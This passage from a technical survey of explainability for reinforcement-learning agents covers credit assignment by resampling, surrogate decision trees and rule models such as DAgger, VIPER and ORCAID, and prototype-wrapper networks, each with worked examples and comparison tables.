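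### Crediting each step with a change in expected outcome

One way to avoid the redrawing problem is to compare neighbouring steps. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) keeps the recorded history up to each step, samples many complete continuations and averages their final rewards. Each average estimates the value function at that point in the run, and the change from one point to the next can serve as a score for the step between them.

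In Mahale's chain, the expected outcome is 0.5 at the start and still 0.5 after the first coin flip. It rises to 0.95 after the retrieval, stays there after the second coin flip and reaches 1 after the execution. The steps therefore score 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05, which separates the irrelevant coin flips from the other two steps. If the execution had reversed the effect of the retrieval, the scores would be 0, 0.45, 0 and −0.45, so the retrieval would still keep its score.

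The scores are less satisfactory when two steps cause a failure together. Shah tested a case in which each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time and the outcome is bad only if both do. At the start, the chance of a bad outcome is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The first error raises it to 0.3 and gets a score of 0.21, while the second raises it to 1 and gets 0.70, although neither error alone would have caused a bad outcome.

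Shapley values divide the blame equally. The steps take the place of features, and $v(S)$ is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the rest. Keeping neither error gives 0.09, keeping one gives 0.3 and keeping both gives 1. Each step's value is then

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.455$$

Shah's program used random samples to estimate Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no effect. However, computing Shapley values requires the user to keep some late steps while redrawing earlier ones, so the values can depend on the same implausible combinations as Mahale's forced steps.

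Most steps may not need such analysis. *CARL* (2025) measured how much the final reward of web-search agents varied when just one action was resampled. The standard deviation exceeded 0.4 in about 10% of states and was low in most of the others. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the maximum standard deviation is 0.5, so in those 10% of states the agent could easily succeed or fail depending on one action.

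No method that redraws actions from the agent's policy can measure the effect of an action the agent always takes in a given state. The redrawn action is the same as the original, so the measured effect is zero, however harmful the action was. Mahale recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original, since a zero effect is uninformative if the action never changed. This matters especially for trained control policies, many of which are deterministic. EDGE's test and StateMask avoid the problem by using random actions, but they then show the effect of actions the agent would never take. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) compares each past action with its alternatives, but it assumes that the user knows the environment's transition probabilities.

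Replaying a language-model agent is also difficult in practice. Mahale cites an experiment in which a model with sampling randomness switched off still gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, because the results depended on how busy the server was. Small effects can therefore be artefacts of the hardware. Shah used simulated tools because repeating a real refund hundreds of times would be expensive. Shah and Mahale both checked their numbers on artificial chains with known answers. Mahale has also published a plan for a test on a working system but has not yet run it.

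## Running a surrogate in place of the agent

In the earlier sections, the original agent was still involved whenever a surrogate controlled anything. Lu and colleagues refitted their radar surrogate to the agent at every step, and Mern and colleagues let the original network choose among the actions on the policy tree. Some developers want to replace the network entirely, because a small tree or set of rules is easier to check for safety and can run on a simple microcontroller.

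The obvious way to build a surrogate that can replace the agent is to train a simple model to imitate it by behaviour cloning. The model can agree with the agent on nearly all the recorded states and still fail when it acts in the agent's place.

### Agreement per step and over a whole run

Suppose a surrogate picks the same action as the agent 95% of the time. If its errors at different steps are independent, the chance that it matches the agent for 20 steps in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 100 steps, the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

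Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few unusual episodes, most runs would be free of them. But errors can also compound, because the 95% figure no longer applies once an error takes the surrogate outside the recorded states.

A deviation may do little or no harm, though. At the first of the two road junctions described earlier, a wrong turn loses the car no points, while at the second it loses 10. A robot that drifts slightly off its path may be able to correct itself on the next step.

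Ross and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let a run last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. If an imitator $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound has one factor of $T$ because the imitator can make its first error at any of $T$ steps, and another because, in the worst case, that error costs 1 at every remaining step. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 10. With an error rate of 5%, the bound is 500, which is uninformative because the total cost can't exceed 100.

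Mistakes can accumulate this fast. In an example that Ross and colleagues cite, a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output, so one mistake makes the following outputs wrong until a second mistake happens to reverse it. At an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, rather than the one expected from the training error.

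### DAgger

The remedy is to train the imitator on the states that it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues call their method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and train a first imitator on them.
2. Run the imitator and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train a new imitator on everything collected so far.
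5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the imitator that does best in validation.

If the imitator drifts toward the edge of a road, the next dataset will include the expert's way back to the middle.

The matching bound depends on how much harm one mistake can do. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate on the imitator's own states. Then

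$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

If the expert can undo any wrong action at a total cost of 2, then $u$ is 2 however long the run is. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost is at most 0.2 instead of 10. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

DAgger is a way to find an imitator with a low error rate on its own states. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of its imitators satisfies the linear bound up to a constant. In this version of the bound, $\epsilon$ is the average error of the best single policy the chosen type of model can represent, measured on the states from all the rounds. If the model is too simple to copy the expert on those states, this error is large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also requires a strongly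 convex loss, which roughly means that the loss curves upward everywhere and has a single lowest point.

Step 3 is tedious for a human expert, who has to label thousands of situations after the fact, but a trained network can do it with little compute. It is impossible when the developer has only logs of the agent's behaviour and cannot query the agent.

### VIPER

DAgger in its basic form counts every disagreement equally, whether or not it matters. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this with VIPER, which builds decision trees and gives each state a weight equal to the return that the worst action would lose there:

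$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In each round, VIPER samples the collected states with probabilities proportional to these weights and trains an ordinary decision tree on the sample. If the agent has no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. For the road-sign car, the weight is 0 at the first junction and 10 at the second, so the first junction never enters the training sample. The tree may then turn left there even though the agent turns right, which doesn't reduce the return but makes the tree wrong about what the agent does.

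Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to prove that counting disagreements with the best policy can rank a worse policy above a better one. The agent starts in the middle and has $T$ steps. An exit near the left end gives a reward of $T$, and the right end gives slightly less. The best policy is to go left and take the exit. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy only at the exit, which it walks past, and it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees in every state except the last, but it earns almost the maximum.

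Weighting made the trees much smaller. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967:

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

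VIPER has no guarantee like DAgger's, because the loss for decision trees is not convex. Most of these trees are also too large for a person to read. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. For a given state in Pong, software calculated in less than three seconds how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. The same calculation for a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states, and had not finished after an hour on a fifth.

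These checks also exposed an error in the tree for simplified Pong. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. The original network did not fail there, although the tree and the network both had perfect scores in ordinary play. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

### Optimal small trees

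A decision tree small enough for people to read, with perhaps eight leaves, often can't represent the agent's policy. It then takes a different route through the environment, where training examples from the agent's route are of little use.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, dropped imitation and searched directly for the small tree with the highest return. Their method, OMDT, gives the problem to a standard optimisation solver. The solver chooses the feature and threshold at each branching point, the action at each leaf, and a number $x_{s,a}$ for how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. It maximises

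$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, r(s,a)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. The frequencies must be consistent with the environment's transition probabilities, and $x_{s,a}$ must be zero unless the tree picks $a$ in $s$. When the solver moves a threshold, the state occupancy changes with it, so states that the tree no longer reaches stop affecting the result.

Vos and Verwer compared trees with at most eight leaves on 13 small problems. After two hours of computation, OMDT did better than VIPER on eight problems, equally well on three and worse on two. On a 12-by-12 frozen lake with holes in the ice, OMDT scored 0.68 and VIPER 0.19, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the score of the best possible policy of any size. VIPER had used part of its tree for the right side of the lake, where the optimal policy often goes, but its tree never went there and fell into holes on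 the left.

OMDT needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, which is rarely available outside small problems. In the largest test, a game of Tic-Tac-Toe with 2,424 states, it scored 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER scored 0.80. We also can't learn anything about an existing agent from an OMDT tree, because the solver never uses the agent.

### Rules for continuous actions

An ordinary decision tree outputs one fixed value per leaf, so it needs many leaves to approximate a command that varies smoothly, such as the torque on a robot's joint. Two methods from 2026 instead divide the state space into regions and fit a linear formula in each.

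*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of features instead of a single one. For example, the car that sees its distance to an obstacle in two frames starts to brake when the difference between the readings exceeds 1.5 m, which corresponds to a speed of 15 m/s. An oblique split can test this difference directly, while an ordinary tree would have to approximate it with a staircase of splits on the separate readings.

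ORCAID works as follows:

1. Run the agent and group similar states into clusters, so that common situations don't dominate. Sample new states around the cluster centres and query the agent in each.
2. Split the states in two so that a separate linear formula on each side fits the agent's actions as well as possible. Repeat within each part.
3. Remove features that barely affect the fit, and merge neighbouring regions if one formula suits both.
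4. Run the resulting rules, collect states where they differ strongly from the agent, and retrain, as in DAgger. Stop if the return falls or if no such states remain.

Step 1 adds independent noise to each continuous feature, so, like LIME, it can produce impossible states. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues keep the noise small, especially in the harder tasks.

They tested ORCAID on nine control problems against three other surrogates, also trained with DAgger. Here are the results for five of the problems, with ordinary decision trees for comparison. Return is a percentage of the agent's return, error is 1,000 times the mean squared difference from the agent's action, and size is the number of coefficients and conditions in the model. Errors are comparable only within a row.

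| Task | ORCAID: return | Error | Size | Tree: return | Error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% | 17 | 24 | 99% | 20 | 185 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% | 71 | 316 | 39% | 102 | 4,099 |
| Double pendulum | 103% | 12 | 146 | 5% | 42 | 4,147 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 89% | 51 | 720 | 17% | 56 | 4,238 |
| Half-cheetah | 78% | 51 | 3,215 | 47% | 72 | 6,032 |

A person could study the whole surrogate for Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The half-cheetah surrogate has 3,215 numbers, too many for anyone to study in full, and still loses more than a fifth of the return. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues assessed readability by asking six language models to compare the surrogates. Their judgments favored ORCAID over ordinary trees in seven tasks and were evenly split on the hopper and the half-cheetah. It is unknown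 whether people would agree.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* describes a second way to divide the state space, using the cells of a Voronoi diagram. Each cell has a centre, and a state belongs to the cell whose centre is nearest. The method starts with one cell and one linear formula fitted to the agent's recorded actions. It uses the agent's critic, the network that estimates Q-values, to score the formula's actions in states far from the centre. It then clusters the states with the lowest scores, places new cells at the cluster centres, and refits all the formulas.

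One Mountain Car surrogate had just three cells. In the cell that covers the bottom of the valley, the force on the car was

$$F = -1.846\,x + 39.945\,v - 1.567$$

where $x$ is the position and $v$ the velocity. At $x = -0.5$, the force on a stationary car is about −0.64, which pushes it backwards up the left slope. Once the car is moving right faster than about 0.016, the force becomes positive and speeds it up. In the cell furthest up the right slope, the force is always 1. A reader can follow the whole strategy from these formulas.

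The experiments compared this method with a version that places new cells at random:

| Task | Agent's return | Critic: return | Cells | Random: return | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Bipedal walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

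The critic mainly reduces the number of cells needed. It clearly improved the return only for the walker, where the surrogate still lost 28% of the agent's return. Ranking states by Q-value may also add unnecessary cells, because a low Q-value can mean either that the formula produced a bad action or that no action would have helped. VIPER weights each state by the difference between two values, so a state where no action would help gets a weight close to zero. The Voronoi method uses a single value, so it can add a cell in such a state even if the formula already copies the agent perfectly.

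### A replacement or an explanation

The Voronoi experiments measured return but not agreement with the agent's actions. Return is a reasonable test if the surrogate is meant to replace the agent, but the wrong one if it is meant to explain the agent, because a surrogate can earn a high return by acting differently. The double pendulum rules earned 103% of the agent's return, which an exact copy would do only by chance.

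Low error does not guarantee a high return either. Two of the other surrogates that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested were Cubist, which fits linear formulas in regions with single-feature boundaries, and RuleFit, which combines many short rules in one linear formula. Several pairs of results from the same task separate the two measures:

| Task | Surrogate | Error | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | ORCAID | 12 | 103% |
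| Double pendulum | Cubist | 12 | 69% |
| Lunar Lander | RuleFit | 100 | 79% |
| Lunar Lander | Ordinary tree | 102 | 39% |
| Hopper | RuleFit | 77 | 85% |
| Hopper | Ordinary tree | 56 | 17% |

On the hopper, the surrogate that copied the agent less accurately achieved five times the return of the more accurate one. An average error doesn't show where the mistakes occur. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest that small deviations matter so much on the double pendulum because they quickly unbalance the pole. Cubist's return on the double pendulum also varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

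The two aims also require testing the surrogate in different states. A replacement has to work in the states it reaches itself, whereas an explanation of the agent's recorded decisions has to match the agent in the states the agent reached. Compounding error doesn't affect such an explanation, because the surrogate never acts, but it does matter if someone uses the surrogate to forecast the agent's next 20 steps. Using DAgger to train a better replacement can make a small surrogate worse as an explanation. DAgger adds states that only the surrogate visits, and a small tree that uses leaves on them has fewer left for the agent's own states.

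Even perfect agreement would not show how the network computes its actions. A tree that tests only the arrow would match both of the road-sign cars that drive identically, even though one of them also uses the distance.

A surrogate can be useful even when it is neither a good replacement for the agent nor a faithful copy of it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues extended LEGIBLE to continuous actions, using mirrored rules from the surrogate. For a simulated swimmer, their method found an improvement in 61% of tests and raised the return by up to 4.2%. Models with only two regions were often enough to find a weakness. Here a rule only has to suggest a change worth trying, because a test in the environment shows whether the change helps.

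### Explanations in words

A branch of a decision tree is a list of conditions, which software can turn into sentences. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a tree with DAgger, took the branch for the current state, and had a language model write the explanation from that branch and a description of the task.

In a simulated search-and-rescue task, one agent explored every room before clearing any rubble. In states where a rescuer would have made the same move, GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy correctly in 90% of explanations when it had the branch, and in none when it had only examples of the agent's behaviour or no information about it. Without the branch, it failed because it assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people as soon as possible.

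The language model therefore depends on the tree, and an error in the tree is likely to end up in the text. The model can also invent details. Explanations based on branches contained fewer invented details, but the 29 participants in a study could not reliably spot those that remained. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the text reflects how the agent decides. The agents in their accuracy tests were hand-written programs, whose rules a tree may copy more easily than those of a trained network.

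In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a language model only to translate the user's question into a database query. They used a fixed template to write the answer, for example that the agent tilts an antenna upwards when interference is below medium and signal strength is low to medium. They also tried language models for writing the answer, but the models left out some of the information.

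They then converted the text back into rules and ran the rules in place of the agent, which makes errors in the explanation measurable. On a simulated mobile network, the original agent scored 11.08. Rules with two levels per feature, "low" and "high", matched the agent in 70% of recorded states and scored 10.88. Rules with six levels matched it in 80% but scored 10.10. An operator would therefore choose the two-level rules to replace the agent but the six-level rules to understand what it does.

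In Lunar Lander, the two-level rules agreed with the agent only 41% of the time on average, so a reader using them to predict the agent's next action would be wrong more often than right.

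## Adding a prototype layer to a trained agent

The surrogates in the earlier sections are separate models that imitate the agent. A developer with access to the agent's network can instead keep most of it and replace only the last layer, so that the agent chooses every action by comparing the current state with a few example states. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) does this with the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which applies ProtoPNet's idea to policies. A self-driving car, for example, turns left because the current state looks like an example of a left bend.

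PW-Net chooses the actions itself, so its scores show how the wrapped agent chose them. They explain the original agent only to the extent that the two agents behave alike.

### From a state to an action

PW-Net requires a policy network that consists of an encoder followed by one linear layer. The encoder $f_{\text{enc}}$ turns the state into a latent vector $z$, and the last layer computes the action from it:

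$$\pi(s) = W f_{\text{enc}}(s) + b$$

PW-Net keeps the encoder and discards the last layer. It then computes an action as follows:

1. Pass the state through the encoder to get $z$.
2. For each action $i$ and each of its prototypes $j$, pass $z$ through a small projection network $h_{i,j}$ to get $z_{i,j}$.
3. Compare $z_{i,j}$ with the prototype $p_{i,j}$, which is an example state after it has gone through the same encoder and projection network. With $d$ as the distance between them, the score is

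$$\text{sim} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

4. Multiply each score by a fixed weight $W'_{i,j}$ and add up the results for each action.

The score is the same as ProtoPNet's, but it compares whole states, while ProtoPNet looks for the best-matching region of an image.

A person chooses the example states and the weights in advance. Kenny and colleagues tested PW-Net on Car Racing, a game in which the agent sees a track from above and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. Their prototypes stood for turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking.

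Training changes only the projection networks. In this step, a form of behaviour cloning, the developer runs the original agent, records its states and actions, and trains the projections until PW-Net's actions are close to the recorded ones. The prototypes also pass through the projections, so their positions change during training, and the program stores the final positions.

Suppose an agent can turn left or right and has one prototype for each, with a weight of 1. In the current state, the distances (invented here) are 0.5 and 2, and $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter:

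| Prototype | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left bend | 0.5 | log(1.25 / 0.25) = 1.61 |
| Right bend | 2 | log(5 / 4) = 0.22 |

To convert the scores into probabilities, the network takes the exponential of each, which gives 5 and 1.25, and divides each result by their sum. The agent therefore turns left with probability 5/6.25, or 80%.

If the agent steers continuously from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the designer can give the left prototype a weight of −1 instead. The weighted sum is then 0.22 − 1.61 = −1.39. *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* (Dobravec and Žabkar, 2026) describes using a tanh function to keep such commands within range. Here it gives −0.88, a sharp left turn. Steering needs two prototypes because a single one with a fixed weight could steer only one way, given that scores are practically never negative.

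The scores also show when a state resembles none of the examples. At distances of 10 and 11, both scores are about 0.01 and the probability of turning left is 50.04%. An agent that always takes the more likely action would still turn left, although the examples provide almost no support for that choice. Dobravec and Žabkar suggest that a person should approve actions when similarity is low.

### Prototypes written by hand

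*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applies PW-Net's design to a simulated solar plant that stores energy in a battery and as hydrogen. Every hour, the agent sets the power of the battery, the electrolyser that makes hydrogen, and the fuel cells that turn hydrogen back into electricity. The reward is the income from sales minus the cost of running and wearing out the equipment.

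Xiong and colleagues used common sense to write four example states, or prototypes. The prototype for charging the battery has a low electricity price, plenty of solar power and an empty battery. The prototype for discharging it has a high price, little solar power and a full battery. The other two describe similar situations for the electrolyser and the fuel cells. The battery's command is its score for charging minus its score for discharging. They set the weights by hand because learned weights could link one prototype to several unwanted actions.

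They compared this wrapper with one that uses cluster centres from the agent's data as prototypes, and with one that learns its prototypes during training. The table shows the average reward:

| | Battery and hydrogen | Both, storage costs ignored | Battery only | Hydrogen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 12.4 | 24.4 | 14.7 | 7.7 |
| Hand-written prototypes | 7.4 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
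| Cluster centres | −98.4 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| Learned prototypes | −7,738 | −6,979 | −5,055 | −5,944 |

With hand-written prototypes, the reward was close to the agent's in three of the four cases and 40% lower in the first. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because a separate comparison of the same four cases lists different rewards, from −32 to 337, with no explanation.

In the hydrogen-only case, the cluster centres earned more than the agent, but their mean squared error against its actions was 8.4, compared with 0.13 for the hand-written prototypes. Xiong and colleagues write that they want some divergence from the agent so that the wrapper learns a policy based on the prototypes, but this aim suits a wrapper meant to replace the agent better than one meant to explain it.

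### A score can be the command in another form

The projection networks are trained only to reproduce the agent's commands, so they can place a state at whatever distance from a prototype gives the right command. A high score therefore does not show that the agent recognised a familiar situation.

Suppose the electrolyser has one prototype with a weight of 1, and the agent's command in some state is 2. The score must then be 2, which requires a distance of 0.40. Successful training puts every state with that command at the same distance from the prototype, whether or not the state resembles the human-written example. The score therefore contains no information beyond the command.

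When there are two prototypes, as in the battery example, training determines only the difference between their scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same command as scores of 2 and 0, although a reader would probably interpret them differently. Neither pair is evidence that the original network compared the state with anything.

This flexibility may also explain why very different prototypes can lead to almost the same return, as several results below suggest.

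### Learning prototypes with the rest of the wrapper

Choosing examples by hand takes time and knowledge of the task. *ProtoX* (2022) had already learned prototypes for an agent, and Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, combined that aim with PW-Net. Their Shared-PW-Net learns a pool of prototypes that several actions can share:

1. Record the agent's states and actions. For each action, divide the states in which the agent takes it into clusters, and use the cluster centres as the first prototypes.
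2. Give each action a few slots. Each slot has a set of probabilities for using each prototype in the pool.
3. Train the prototypes, slots, final weights and a single projection network together to imitate the agent.
4. Gradually sharpen the probabilities until each slot uses one prototype. A penalty discourages two slots of the same action from using the same one.
5. After the first 10 passes through the data, replace each prototype with its nearest real example every second pass.

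Step 4 uses a technique called Gumbel-softmax. If slot $k$ gives prototype $i$ the value $q_i$, its share of the slot is

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\bigl((q_i+\eta_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_m \exp\bigl((q_m+\eta_m)/\tau\bigr)}$$

where $\eta_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.001 during training. Leaving out the noise, two prototypes with values of 0.6 and 0.4 get shares of 55% and 45% at the start. By the end, the first has practically the whole slot. The gradual change lets ordinary gradient-based training adjust what would otherwise be an all-or-nothing choice.

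In one Car Racing model with six prototypes, two prototypes of right-hand bends were used for both steering and braking. A reader could see from this that the agent tends to slow down for bends. But because the final weights are also learned, a person has to work out after training what each prototype means.

Borzillo and colleagues compared Shared-PW-Net with the original PW-Net and with two simpler variants that also learn their prototypes and weights. The variant PW-Net\* replaces its prototypes with real examples only at the end of training, while PW-Net\*\* does so as often as Shared-PW-Net. Error is the mean squared difference from the agent's commands, and agreement is the share of steps with the same action:

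| | Car Racing: return | Error | Pong: return | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 218.4 | – | 11.9 | – |
| PW-Net | 218.6 | 0.06 | 10.7 | 88.9% |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.4 | 0.44 | 13.0 | 88.1% |
| PW-Net\* | 112.1 | 343.8 | 8.9 | 84.8% |
| PW-Net\*\* | 112.0 | 2.88 | 10.0 | 81.7% |

Shared-PW-Net got about the same return as PW-Net in Car Racing, but its error was seven times as large. The two failed variants had the same return, but their errors differed by a factor of about 120. Evidently, many different combinations of steering and braking can get a car round the track, and many others can fail to.

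In Pong, both successful wrappers chose a different action from the agent on about one step in nine. If those disagreements were independent, a wrapper would have an 8% to 10% chance of matching the agent for 20 steps in a row. Some of the disagreements are probably harmless, since the game has six actions but the paddle can only move up, move down or stay still. But Shared-PW-Net scored higher than the agent and PW-Net scored lower, although they agreed with it almost equally often.

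### Selecting prototypes in a separate stage

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, also wanted to avoid choosing examples by hand, but they separated the choice of prototypes from the training of the wrapper. Their first stage selects one real state for each class of action:

1. Run the agent and record the latent vector and action at each step.
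2. Sort the steps into classes by action, and give each class a proxy, a vector that starts at random and will come to represent the class.
3. Train a small network to map the latent vectors into a space where states lie close to their own class's proxy and far from the others.
4. At the same time, train it to preserve the geometry of the latent vectors.
5. Select the recorded state nearest to each proxy.

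Their second stage holds these prototypes fixed and trains an ordinary PW-Net around them.

The geometry in step 4 is based on the idea that an agent's latent vectors lie near a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full latent space. The method approximates this surface with flat patches. It starts a patch from one state and its nearest neighbours, then tries to add further neighbours one at a time. It keeps a neighbour if a flat patch, usually with three dimensions, can still reconstruct all the patch's points with at least 90% quality.

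For two states, let $o$ be the distance of one from the other's patch and $p$ the distance between them along it. Their similarity, which the method then averages over both directions, is

$$s' = \frac{1}{(1+o^2)^{N_\alpha}}\cdot\frac{1}{(1+p)^{N_\beta}}$$

With exponents of 4 and 0.5, which Vamshi and Yang used in their sensitivity tests, a state one unit along the patch has a similarity of 0.71, while a state one unit away from the patch has a similarity of only 0.06. The training then penalises any pair whose distance in the new space differs from

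$$\delta\,(1-s), \qquad \delta = 2$$

so the first pair should end up about 0.6 apart and the second about 1.9. Two states that are equally far apart in the agent's latent space can therefore end up at very different distances.

As printed, the formula in step 3 penalises states for being close to their own proxy and far from the other proxies, which is the opposite of what the text describes. Anyone who reimplements this step may want to check the signs.

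Vamshi and Yang compared the average returns in six environments:

| | New method | PW-Net | PW-Net\* | Cluster centres | Original agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.9 | 220.7 | −10.2 | −1.6 | 219.6 |
| Pong | 15.0 | 10.7 | 8.6 | −19.5 | 12.1 |
| Bipedal walker | 312.1 | 308.3 | 197.9 | −105.7 | 312.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 218.0 | 216.4 | 131.0 | −423.4 | 214.8 |
| Humanoid Standup | 75,113 | 74,980 | – | – | 74,931 |
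| Acrobot | −83.1 | −84.7 | – | – | −85.5 |

The new method clearly beat PW-Net only in Pong. Vamshi and Yang describe the comparison as controlled, but they reused PW-Net's published results for Pong and Car Racing because they could not reproduce the original choice of prototypes. The difference in Pong could therefore come from the training runs as well as the prototypes.

The table also does not show that careful selection of prototypes matters much for the return. In Humanoid Standup and Acrobot, where nobody had chosen prototypes by hand, the "PW-Net" column uses the average of each class, which did about as well as the new method. The cluster centres did very badly, even though clustering with only one cluster gives an average, so something other than the position of the prototypes probably caused the failure. In the energy study, for example, the version with cluster centres also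 learned its final weights.

The separate stage offers a repeatable way to find prototypes without an expert. Selecting them took about seven hours on one graphics card, or two hours when the program computed similarities in parallel.

### Why joint learning sometimes fails

Vamshi and Yang justify their two stages by citing PW-Net\*, which learns its prototypes while it learns to act and scored −10.2 in their Car Racing test. But Borzillo and colleagues reported 112.1 for a variant with the same name and 219.4 for their own jointly trained wrapper.

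The agent probably doesn't explain the difference, because both groups started from the same publicly available Car Racing agent, and it earned almost the same return in both papers. The training procedures differed more. Vamshi and Yang describe extra PW-Net\* losses that cluster and separate the prototypes, and they trained their wrappers for 10 passes through the data. Borzillo and colleagues don't mention those losses for PW-Net\*, and they sharpened Shared-PW-Net's slots over 30 passes. They also averaged over 15 random seeds, compared with five training runs in the later paper. The 122-point gap therefore suggests that the method is very sensitive to the training procedure.

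Borzillo and colleagues credit joint learning's success to both the slots and the initial prototypes from clustering. But Shared-PW-Net still earned between 211 and 219 in Car Racing when its prototypes started at random, so the clustering cannot be essential. Replacing prototypes with real examples during training isn't enough, because PW-Net\*\* did this and still failed. The shared pool and its slots are therefore the most likely cause, although no experiment changed only these.

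Two other attempts learned prototypes together with the policy, without a trained agent to copy. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) tested this on simulated walking robots, and no run produced a successful gait. One version had a higher average return on the half-cheetah than the paper's main method, which selects prototypes from recorded trajectories, but its individual runs showed that it had not learned to walk properly.

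*This State Looks Like That* had more success with ProtoSAC, which builds prototypes into Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. ProtoSAC matched ordinary Soft Actor-Critic on eight tasks, so joint learning is possible despite the failures of PW-Net\*.

### Turning continuous actions into classes

ProtoPNet learns prototypes for each class, so every training image needs a class label. If an agent has only a few discrete actions, the action it chooses can serve as the label, but a continuous steering command such as −0.3 doesn't belong to any natural class.

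Vamshi and Yang label each state with the command that has the largest absolute value. For Car Racing, they first split steering into left and right, which gives four classes: accelerate, brake, left and right. A state in which the car steers left at 0.6 and brakes at 0.5 is labeled "left", and the label omits the braking. A state in which the car steers left at 0.05 and does nothing else is also labeled "left", so one prototype has to represent both a sharp turn under braking and a tiny correction.

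Using absolute sizes also discards direction. A walking robot may push a joint forward in one state and backward in another, and both states get the same label. Vamshi and Yang say that they want to capture the dominant tendency rather than reconstruct the exact command, and that performance did not suffer. But the classes only determine which states become prototypes. The wrapper still learns to output continuous commands, so its return is weak evidence about whether the classes make sense.

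Borzillo and colleagues lose less information when they choose their initial prototypes. They assign a state to a command's group if the command's absolute value in that state is larger than its average. A state in which the car both steers and brakes can then belong to both groups, and a state with only a tiny correction probably belongs to neither.

ProtoSAC gives each prototype its own Gaussian distribution over continuous actions instead of a class, and the agent mixes these distributions according to the similarity scores. A prototype could then stand for "steer left at about 0.6 and brake at about 0.5", which a single label cannot express. However, the agent must be trained this way from the start, so ProtoSAC can't explain an agent that already exists.

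### Examples that people cannot picture

People can easily compare two photographs of a woodpecker's head, but many agents observe lists of sensor readings, as in four of the six environments that Vamshi and Yang tested. In one of these, Humanoid Standup, a simulated person has to get up from the floor using 17 joint commands, and a prototype is a long row of numbers. Vamshi and Yang consider it impractical to choose such prototypes by hand.

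One workaround is for the developer to write down an ideal command, such as full power to one joint and none to the others, and look for the recorded state in which the agent's action was closest to it. This gives a real example, but someone looking at its numbers still may not see why the agent acted that way.

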